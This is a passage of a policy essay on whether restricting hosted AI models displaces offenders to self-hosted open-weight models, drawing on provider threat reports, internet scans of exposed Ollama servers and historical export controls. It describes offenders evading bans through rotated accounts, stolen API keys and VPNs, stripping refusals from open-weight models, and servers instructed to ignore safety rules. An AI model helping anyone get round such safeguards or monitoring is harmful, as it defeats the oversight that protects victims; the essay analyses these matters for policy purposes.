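A control on a hosted model is meant to stop a small number of scammers, hackers or state propagandists, but most of the people who lose access are usually programmers, students and office workers. If the intended targets are much more likely than everyone else to switch to private servers, the control can fail even though hardly anyone moves.

### How a low average can mislead

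Suppose a control cuts off 1,000,000 ordinary users and 1,000 intended targets, and 2 percent of the ordinary users and 60 percent of the targets move to self-hosted models.

| | Ordinary users | Intended targets | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose access | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Move to self-hosting | 20,000 | 600 | 20,600 |
| Share that moves | 2% | 60% | about 2.1% |

The control stops only 400 of its 1,000 targets, or 40 percent, although the average looks reassuring. It stops fewer if some of those 400 switch to a rival's hosted model.

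Measuring the average more precisely wouldn't help much, because it would be 2.0 percent if none of the targets moved and 2.1 percent if all of them did. A random survey of 1,000 blocked users would include about one target, who might not answer honestly. The usage figures from OpenRouter and Ramp have the same weakness, since they don't separate harmful use from other use.

Using the average displacement rate also gives the wrong break-even point in the D × r test. At the average rate of 2.1 percent, self-hosted use would have to be about 49 times as harmful as hosted use before the control backfired. But if the targets do all the harm, the relevant rate is 60 percent, and the control backfires once self-hosted use is more than about 1.7 times as harmful.

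The average is more misleading for some controls than for others. An order that bars all foreigners, like the one on Fable 5, mostly cuts off ordinary users. When a provider bans accounts it has caught running scams, nearly everyone cut off is a target. The ban may therefore have a much higher displacement rate than the order while pushing far fewer people onto private servers.

### Whether small obstacles deter offenders

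The 60 percent in the example is hypothetical and may be too high. Setting up a server is much harder than opening a chat page, and many offenders have little skill or patience. Criminologists have found that opportunists tend to give up when someone blocks their usual method.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and prepare reports on its victims. A few of its workers were careless enough to ask for tax advice and give their occupation as "scammer". They might not bother to run their own model, but the network had also connected an automated chatbot to OpenAI's API, so somebody in it had technical skills. One such person could set up a model for the whole organisation, and translating flirtatious messages doesn't require a frontier model.

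Unskilled offenders can also buy tools they can't make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The seller depended heavily on AI and might have struggled without a hosted model, but the customers needed no AI model. After studying 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk offenders, and that how well they coordinated their AI tools mattered more.

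The built-in refusals of open-weight models are another weak obstacle. Offenders can remove them in minutes, as the UK AI Security Institute found, or download a model that someone else has altered. The cost of hardware may deter people who need the best open-weight models for difficult attacks, but a gaming graphics card is enough for a scammer.

### What criminals and state groups use

Threat reports from AI companies show that many offenders work hard to stay on hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China that tried to register accounts automatically or pooled many accounts behind one connection. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using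 only stolen API keys, which let software use a customer's account. Stolen keys provide free computing power and make the attacker's requests look like the customer's, so they can be more attractive than a private server.

People sometimes choose hosted models even when good open-weight ones are available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and write posts criticising American technology policy. OpenAI could not tell why they had not used Chinese models.

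These offenders persisted, which counts against the view that small obstacles deter them. But they got around the obstacles without self-hosting, so their behavior doesn't support the critics' prediction either.

The reports can't show how common each response is, because a provider catches only people who use its service. A criminal who has always worked on a private server won't appear in the provider's logs, and neither will someone who gave up after a ban. To estimate the displacement rate among targets, researchers would have to follow a group of banned users and find out what each did next.

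The clearest example of self-hosting comes from a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and the use of locally run AI models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.

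OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used those models. An organisation with hundreds of staff can plan a campaign without AI, so the case does not show that an open-weight model replaced ChatGPT. It does show that refusing a request may not stop a well-resourced group. The campaign had little visible effect. The posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, and the user reported that social media companies had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

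The user exposed the campaign by returning to ChatGPT for an editing job. Combining models in this way seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of offenders who appeared to use several models. One group used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that it wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A provider can therefore still discover an operation when it can't see most of it.

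When offenders don't return to a provider, investigators may be able to examine only what the offenders made. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had prepared an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The style of the code made Google highly confident that an AI model had helped them. Google didn't believe the model was its own, Gemini, but didn't identify another, so perhaps only the criminals know whether a provider hosted it. Google still worked with the software's maker to disrupt the attack, and thinks this may have prevented it.

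### What a provider's logs make possible

A provider that can read an offender's requests may discover an operation before its victims do. An AI provider may see someone planning propaganda that a social media company would usually see only once it was circulating. For example, Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic banned the agency before the sites had built a real audience.

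Providers can also use logs to identify who is behind an operation. Three Iranian propaganda groups used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but named their institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude. Providers can compare such findings with one another. OpenAI confirmed that it had already disrupted a group that Anthropic later described in a threat report.

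Some victims get help as a result. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One had broken into a software company and taken data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts and contacted governments, other companies and victims to help repair the damage.

Providers can also disable malicious software that depends on a hosted model. Google examined Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap, and it disabled the assets connected with the malware. The malware's operators had prepared for this by making the access keys remotely replaceable, but the malware would still need a working account, unlike software that ran its own model.

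These powers have limits. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used Claude in an operation that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. One company lost its data within hours of the first break-in, so a provider reviewing the logs the next day could only have prevented further attacks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works, and outsiders can't check most of its cases.

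An offender who moves to a private server escapes this monitoring. Victims, police, banks and social media companies can still detect the resulting crimes, but usually later.

### Why lawful users may not want this oversight

The access that helps investigators catch scammers also lets a provider read honest customers' work. A lawyer who has promised to keep evidence confidential, or a journalist who needs to protect a source, can remove that risk by moving to a private server. Kembery notes that running a small model on one's own device avoids the privacy problems of cloud services and may make the model easier to audit. A hospital, for example, can keep its own logs of what its staff ask without sending patient records to an AI company.

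Other lawful users self-host to save money, to prepare for losing access to a hosted model, or to work where the internet connection is poor. Scientists may want to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and security researchers may need to analyze malicious code when a hosted model's safeguards would block that work.

Users who were harmless on a hosted model will mostly remain harmless on a private server. Their departure could make monitoring more efficient, because the provider would have fewer harmless conversations to search. So counting every move to self-hosting as a loss of safety would greatly exaggerate the harm. But ordinary users can create a different problem if they leave their servers open to strangers.

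### Counting exposed servers

Researchers can find some self-hosted models by scanning the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, searched for machines running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. Many were online only briefly, and 36 percent appeared in the scans just once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, from around September 2025, counted 21,100 hosts on a single day. The daily count better indicates how many servers are exposed at any one time.

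Neither count measures displacement. The scans don't show why people installed the models, whether they used hosted ones before, or what they do with them now. They also miss every Ollama server left on the default setting and everyone who uses other software. A careful criminal would presumably keep a server hidden, so the people most relevant to the selection problem are probably the hardest to count.

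The study found 201 hosts whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules, about 0.1 percent of the total. This is a minimum, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions, and a scan for such instructions can't identify every altered model. Running an unrestricted model doesn't prove criminal intent, since some people just dislike refusals.

Most of the exposed machines seem unsuited to the hardest attacks. The most common models on them had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open-weight models. Some oversight also remained, because about a third of the machines were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which could shut them down. Another third were on telecom and residential networks, and the researchers could not determine the network type for nearly a fifth.

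SentinelLABS warns that strangers can send requests to an exposed server without an account, leaving its owner to pay for the electricity. A spammer could use other people's models this way instead of self-hosting. Nearly half of the hosts also advertised tool use, such as running code or contacting other software, which could give an intruder access to private data. The study doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Still, if enough of the 20,000 ordinary movers in the example left their servers open, they could unintentionally add to the harm.

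### How much more harmful self-hosted use might be

For an offender's operation, a rough estimate of r is

r = c × (T ÷ t),

where c is the harm the operation does per month with a self-hosted model, relative to a hosted one, T is how long it lasts on a private server, and t is how long it lasts on a hosted model before the provider stops it. The table uses hypothetical figures and returns to the example in which 60 percent of the targets move. It assumes that the other 40 percent do no further harm.

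| Situation | c | T | t | r | Change in the targets' total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful model, effective monitoring | 1 | 6 months | 1 month | 6 | Rises by 260% |
| Much weaker model, effective monitoring | 0.25 | 6 months | 1 month | 1.5 | Falls by 10% |
| Weaker model, offenders keep evading bans | 0.5 | 6 months | 5 months | 0.6 | Falls by 64% |

A control that reduces harm today may increase it later, because better open-weight models raise c. Better monitoring shortens t, so a provider that is good at catching offenders has more to lose by driving them away.

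For scams and propaganda, c is probably close to 1, because small models can already write and translate short messages. But offenders who return with new accounts make t longer, and banks or social media companies may stop an operation wherever its model runs. I would guess r is usually above 1 for these harms, but not far above it.

For cyberattacks, c should be lower while open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, but this lag may offer only modest protection. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credited their safeguards. The attackers in its report caused harm using its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so an open-weight model may be strong enough for similar attacks long before it matches the frontier.

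The formula doesn't suit a biological attack, which a provider would need to detect before it happened. If an open-weight model could give an attacker the same help, r would depend mainly on how often providers notice such plans in time. If a provider caught nine plans out of ten, one attack would go ahead for every ten planned on private servers, and r would be 10. No public data establish the real detection rate.

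## What earlier controls on dual-use technology show

Governments have often tried to restrict access to technologies with both ordinary and dangerous uses. Five cases resemble AI controls in some way: encryption software, fast computers, commercial satellites, made-to-order DNA and the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Hardly any researchers measured a displacement rate in these cases. Most counted rival products or tracked prices, so each result needs to be checked against other explanations.

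### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the United States kept encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits on its munitions list, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved the controls to the Commerce Department. It let companies export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for products with recovery features, which give someone other than the user a way to unlock the data. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so 56-bit encryption has 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit encryption.

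The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives two purposes for the controls on encryption. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, though senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their ability to eavesdrop in the long run. The other was to let the government monitor and influence what American companies developed. The council recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not abolishing them.

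Foreign companies were already selling substitutes. By May 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey in December 1997 (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). At least 167 used strong encryption, such as a Swiss design with a 128-bit key. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products, on average, about as good as American ones.

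The count can't show that the controls caused this growth, because the researchers updated only the foreign part of the survey. The 1997 survey had listed 963 American products, so foreign ones made up 41 percent of the total. That share would have stayed the same if the number of American products had grown at the same rate, and would have risen to 46 percent if no new American products had appeared. Hoffman and colleagues expected that the number of American products had grown too. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research.

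The German company Brokat is better evidence of displacement. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had broken into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies lost far more business than the US export rule covered.

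The committee also found that the government's push for recovery features had damaged trust in American products. Foreign customers heard from their own governments and local sellers that all American encryption had a back door. Some buyers may therefore have avoided products they could legally have bought, and critics expect customers to react the same way to unpredictable AI controls.

The controls probably did slow the spread of encryption for a while. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls might have discouraged its makers from improving security. As late as 1999, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, which campaigned against the controls, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the free flow of encryption (*Cryptography and Liberty 1999*).

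In January 2000 the government simplified its rules on encryption exports. It still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and required licences for sales to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). The government had thus largely given up on delaying strong encryption but could still monitor what companies exported.

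Foreign competition was only one of the pressures behind this decision. A bill in the U.S. Senate would have allowed exports of American encryption products whenever foreign ones offered the same strength. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* also describes lawsuits that challenged the rules as violations of free speech. The government might have relaxed the rules even if fewer foreign products had existed.

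### High-performance computers

Cold War controls on computer exports are the closest precedent for controls on AI chips. The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 that could stop a member's exports. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries.

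*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) judged that export controls on supercomputers worked well during the Cold War, with few known cases of hostile countries secretly getting and using Western machines. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars each, and their makers sold only a few. The makers' engineers also serviced them on site, where they could notice misuse.

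In the 1990s much cheaper machines caught up. The US government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a threshold. The table combines figures from Goodman and colleagues, McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, is Congress's auditor. The thresholds from 1996 onward are those for countries such as China, Russia and India.

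| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Other machines at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations soon counted as supercomputers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Widely sold servers reached 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones | Servers expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Clusters of ordinary parts reached about 70,000 |
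| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | A four-processor computer expected to reach 24,000 that autumn |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server reached 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

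Goodman and colleagues explained why a threshold could not stay fixed. They estimated a "lower bound of controllability", the speed below which governments and companies can't realistically stop computers from spreading. Computers are harder to control if they are small, numerous, easy to upgrade, old enough to be resold, sold through dealers or cheap in their basic version. For example, a customer could legally buy a server with a few processors and add more without telling the maker. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could sell before losing track of them ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

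A sensible threshold also had an upper bound, set by the least demanding important military task that uncontrollable computers couldn't yet do. In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 and a group of operational tasks at about 10,000, so a threshold could fall between the lower bound and 7,000. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Countries would then be able to do both groups of tasks on computers that nobody could control, because the tasks would need no more computing power than they had in 1995.

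The government could still protect harder tasks by setting a higher threshold. A 1998 follow-up, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It was getting difficult to find a task that was vital to security, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

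### What clusters could and could not replace

The thresholds applied to single machines, but buyers could link many permitted machines into a cluster. GAO reported in 2000 that clusters of readily available parts had reached 2.5 times the new threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. Researchers had built one in India, to which the threshold applied. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

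A cluster could not fully replace a supercomputer of the same rated speed. Goodman and colleagues noted that the links between a cluster's machines were typically 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that divides into independent pieces, such as analysing many images, but poorly on problems such as weather prediction, where the processors must keep exchanging results. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Training an AI model across distant sites has the same communication problem, though methods like DiLoCo have reduced it.

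The controls probably did not cause most of this substitution. Manufacturers combined ordinary processors because workstation sales had already paid for the processors' development, and companies bought the machines because they were cheap. Ordinary computers would have exceeded the thresholds even if no buyer had wanted to avoid a licence.

India's PARAM computer is an exception, because export controls did encourage a rival. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by export conditions and high prices, Indian engineers built their own machine, which they introduced in 1992. It still relied on commercially available Western processors. By 1995 there were more than 30 PARAM systems in India and five other countries.

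In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO testified that the 1995 study lacked evidence for calling high-performance computers uncontrollable. American companies' subsidiaries dominated foreign markets and had to follow US rules. GAO's analysis suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

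If GAO was right, the government gave up some control that it could have kept. Approved licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, mainly because fewer sales needed one. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licences. It bought them under export rules that the government had relaxed, so the purchases are not evidence that controls pushed buyers elsewhere.

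Some buyers broke the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, got 16 IBM computers, and Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. Inspections after delivery were of limited use because they normally confirmed where a computer was but not what it was used for, and location checks on AI chips have the same weakness.

### Commercial satellites

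In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate allegations that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. Congress then moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, effective March 1999, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules also cover controlled American parts inside foreign products, so a European company that used such a part in a satellite needed US permission to launch it from China.

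European manufacturers responded by designing and advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no controlled American parts. China launched some of them. American companies lost world market share after 1999, and the industry blamed the new rules. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list.

The ITAR-free satellites are good evidence of displacement, since manufacturers had little reason to avoid American parts except to escape the rules. The loss of market share is weaker evidence because European manufacturers were already strong competitors, demand for communications satellites fell after the telecoms boom, and exchange rates affected prices. The market is also small. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points of market share.

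A better test would compare customers who wanted a Chinese launch with those who didn't. If the rules caused the losses by blocking Chinese launches, American companies should have lost mainly the first group. If they lost both groups at the same rate, either the rules' paperwork and delays drove customers away, or something other than the rules was responsible.

Lost sales also don't show whether the control met its security aim. The rules may have kept American technology out of Chinese launch sites, even though they helped European manufacturers. But each ITAR-free satellite launched in China gave the Chinese rocket industry money and experience.

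### Gene synthesis

Ordering DNA from a company resembles using a hosted model. The customer sends a sequence to the company, which can compare it with dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse the order. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Like a self-hosted model, it lets the customer work without a company reviewing each request.

The United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to research money. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, and it also covered makers of benchtop machines. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so its original terms may no longer have applied in 2026. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. Both approaches leave gaps because private buyers may receive no federal money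 and suppliers may ignore voluntary guidance.

Sales of benchtop DNA synthesizers would be a poor measure of displacement, because a laboratory may buy one to get DNA the same day or to keep unpublished work confidential. Researchers would need to know whether customers whose orders were refused were more likely to buy a machine than similar customers whose orders were filled.

Moving to a benchtop machine is also harder than downloading a model. The machines make fairly short strands, and joining these into a long gene takes skill. The owner also has to keep buying chemicals. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine's software and stop supporting customers who remove it, although this has little effect on older machines already in use. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from its developer.

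Screening by central suppliers can therefore work as long as the local alternative is inconvenient to use. Better benchtop machines would weaken it, just as better small models weaken controls on hosted ones. But governments can require new machines to have screening built in before they are sold, whereas they can't add safeguards to weights that people have already copied.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

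Criminals make methamphetamine from chemicals, called precursors, that also have legal uses in cold and cough medicines. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals. A few distributors supplied much of the illegal market, so action against them had a large effect.

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracks what happened to methamphetamine and its users. The price tripled, and purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

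The shortage didn't last. The price returned to its earlier level within four months. Purity, admissions and drug arrests took about 18 months to get close to their old levels, presumably because producers found other sources of precursors.

A temporary shortage can still prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions fell by half immediately, then recovered at a steady rate over 18 months, the shortage prevented as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. A policy that looks like a failure after two years may therefore have been worthwhile. It would have done more good if the government had used those months to expand treatment, just as a delay in AI capabilities helps more if defenders use it to fix software.

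The findings on health and purity support each other because they come from different kinds of records and show changes in the same direction. The price finding is less certain because another series of drug prices shows no increase in 1995. The lack of a clear effect on crime is a warning for AI policy too, because a control can sharply reduce use of the restricted product without reducing every harm associated with it.

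Later limits on precursors had a different result. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found that these limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent, but they found no sign of a change in consumption or drug-related arrests. Users had apparently switched to methamphetamine from other states. Regulators would have thought the policy a success if they had counted only local laboratories. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting only closed accounts at a provider.

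Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made the drug's two main precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Controls at those factories could reach meth producers whom a state's rules on local sales would miss, if the countries with the factories cooperated.

### What made controls last

The table divides the computer case into two periods, because the controls worked much better in the first.

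| Case | Could users copy the product? | Could they get a substitute elsewhere? | Did governments coordinate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the 1990s | Yes | Yes, from hundreds of companies | Weakly | The United States relaxed its rules in 2000 |
| Supercomputers in the Cold War | No | Rarely | Strongly | Controls lasted for decades |
| Fast computers in the 1990s | No | Increasingly, by linking ordinary machines | Less after 1994 | The threshold rose almost a thousandfold |
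| Satellites after 1999 | No | Yes, from Europe | Weakly | ITAR-free products appeared, and the United States later relaxed its rules |
| DNA synthesis | No, but a machine can make more | To some extent | Partly | Not yet clear |
| Methamphetamine precursors in 1995 | No | Not at first | Not the main factor | Use fell sharply, then recovered |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since several often occurred together. The most useful comparison is between the two periods of computer controls, because both involved the same product and the same main country imposing the rules. In the 1990s, falling costs and the use of ordinary parts gave buyers alternatives. Coordination weakened at the same time, because CoCom ended in 1994 and its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, left each member free to approve a sale that another had refused.

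A product could be displaced even if nobody could copy it, as with satellites, which European companies could build themselves. Concentrated supply helped the authorities for decades in the Cold War case but only for months in the methamphetamine case, perhaps because the suppliers were not equally hard to replace. A drug producer needed a new source of a simple chemical, while a country without a supercomputer needed an advanced electronics industry.

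CNAS (2023) also points out that many of today's critical technologies come from the commercial sector, which makes them harder to regulate than items designed for military use. Sales to a large civilian market fund improvements, and honest buyers have a reason to oppose the rules.

### Model weights resemble encryption, but chips do not

AI controls combine a product that copies freely with one that doesn't, so no single precedent fits both.

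| Feature | Published model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone can do it at almost no cost | It takes a highly specialised factory |
| Foreign supply | Several Chinese developers publish strong models | China makes alternatives, but not enough of them |
| Cost | The computing power needed for a given result falls each year | Each dollar buys more computing power over time |
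| Coordination needed | Every country with a competitive developer | A few countries in the supply chain |
| Closest precedent | Encryption software | Supercomputers, in both periods |

Published weights closely resemble encryption software in that both can be copied. Once a strong program or a capable model is available abroad, a rule on American exports can't remove it. A hosted model whose provider monitors its use is also more useful to a government than a downloaded foreign model, much as officials had some influence over reviewed American encryption products but not over a Swiss one.

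The comparison with encryption is weaker for new models. A small company with good programmers could write encryption products from published methods, which helps explain why Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies making or selling them. Far fewer companies can train a frontier model, and users of open-weight models depend on some of those companies continuing to publish. The encryption precedent is strong evidence that governments can't recall a model, but weaker evidence that equally good new ones will keep coming.

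Chips look more like Cold War supercomputers because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Allen (2025) recounts that Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers after the October 2022 controls. The later decision to allow some H200 sales was a bigger concession. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. In the 1990s, officials raised thresholds partly because ordinary computers had exceeded them. Washington had more choice about the H200 because it was not an ordinary chip.

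The 1990s are a better guide to what happens as hardware improves. In Goodman and colleagues' terms, the lower bound for AI is the computing power a group can assemble unnoticed, and the upper bound is the computing power needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability. Better hardware raises the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues treated the computing power needed for a military task as fixed, but better training methods reduce the amount needed for AI, so the upper bound also falls toward the lower one.

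Let N be the computing power that the capability needs today and U the amount that a group can assemble unnoticed. If U grows by a factor of a each year and N falls by a factor of g, the two meet after

t = ln(N ÷ U) ÷ ln(a × g) years.

Suppose the capability now requires a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take 48,000 H100s 60 days, and a group can run 100 H100s unnoticed for the same period. N ÷ U is then 480. If hidden computing power doubled every year, as the computer threshold did, and training methods never improved, the gap would close in about nine years. If the training requirement also fell to a third of its previous level each year, the gap would close in about three and a half years. If the requirement fell at that rate but hidden computing power grew by only 40 percent a year, it would take a little over four years.

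These figures are illustrative, and the doubling rate predates AI chips. They also cover only one fixed capability, so a government could control the most demanding training runs for longer, as it did with the fastest computers. The computer precedent supports controls on people who only run a finished model less strongly, because running one takes just a few chips.

Providers of hosted models are closer to DNA suppliers and to the supercomputer vendors that supplied engineers with their machines. All three stay involved after the sale and can notice a dangerous customer. They have the most control when customers need their continuing help and have no good alternative. In 2026, that was more true of difficult cyber work and long agentic tasks than of routine office work.

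## Which rules still reach self-hosted models

The law applies to whoever runs a private server. Governments can also act on the developer that publishes the weights, the repository that stores them, the platforms that serve the same model and the companies that sell the chips. Critics who call private servers "unregulated" usually mean that no AI company can see the requests.

Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints. The developer is the obvious chokepoint, because few companies can train a model worth restricting and those companies need to deal with governments.

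### What developers must do before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It waives the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence.

Developers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. They must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they publish the weights. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a few Chinese models are probably above the EU's threshold.

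Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine matters to a Chinese company with customers in Europe, but much less to one that only uploads model files. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model, but this would not affect existing copies.

The EU AI Act's duties for model developers rarely extend to people who alter a downloaded model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

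The United States has no comparable federal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports before deploying a model, and report critical safety incidents. According to ChinaTalk, its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's.

A federal export rule issued in January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The government rescinded the rule that May. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should reduce foreseeable risks before release. A licensing system might face free-speech lawsuits, as the encryption rules did. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it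 is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

Some developers take precautions voluntarily. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nobody could have forced Z.ai to delay the weights of its next model in the same way.

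### China's draft export catalogue

China may soon have the strongest legal control over new open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three tests:

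- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities

When ChinaTalk checked on 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations, but four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. None of the four came from DeepSeek or Z.ai, though both have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, so their next ones could exceed 2 trillion. A developer could avoid the parameter test by making a model slightly smaller.

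The ranking test could apply to many more models. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the possible criteria include safety, training efficiency and usage. The three models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). If officials accepted OpenRouter's figures as a ranking, all three could need a licence whatever their size.

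The draft restricts hosted use much less than it restricts copies of the weights. The table follows the ministry's explanations as described in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

| How a foreign customer gets a restricted model | Would the developer need a licence? |
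|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website served from China | No |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | No, though the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" precisely |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Yes, but approval may be automatic |
| As weights to run on the customer's own machines | Yes, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property |

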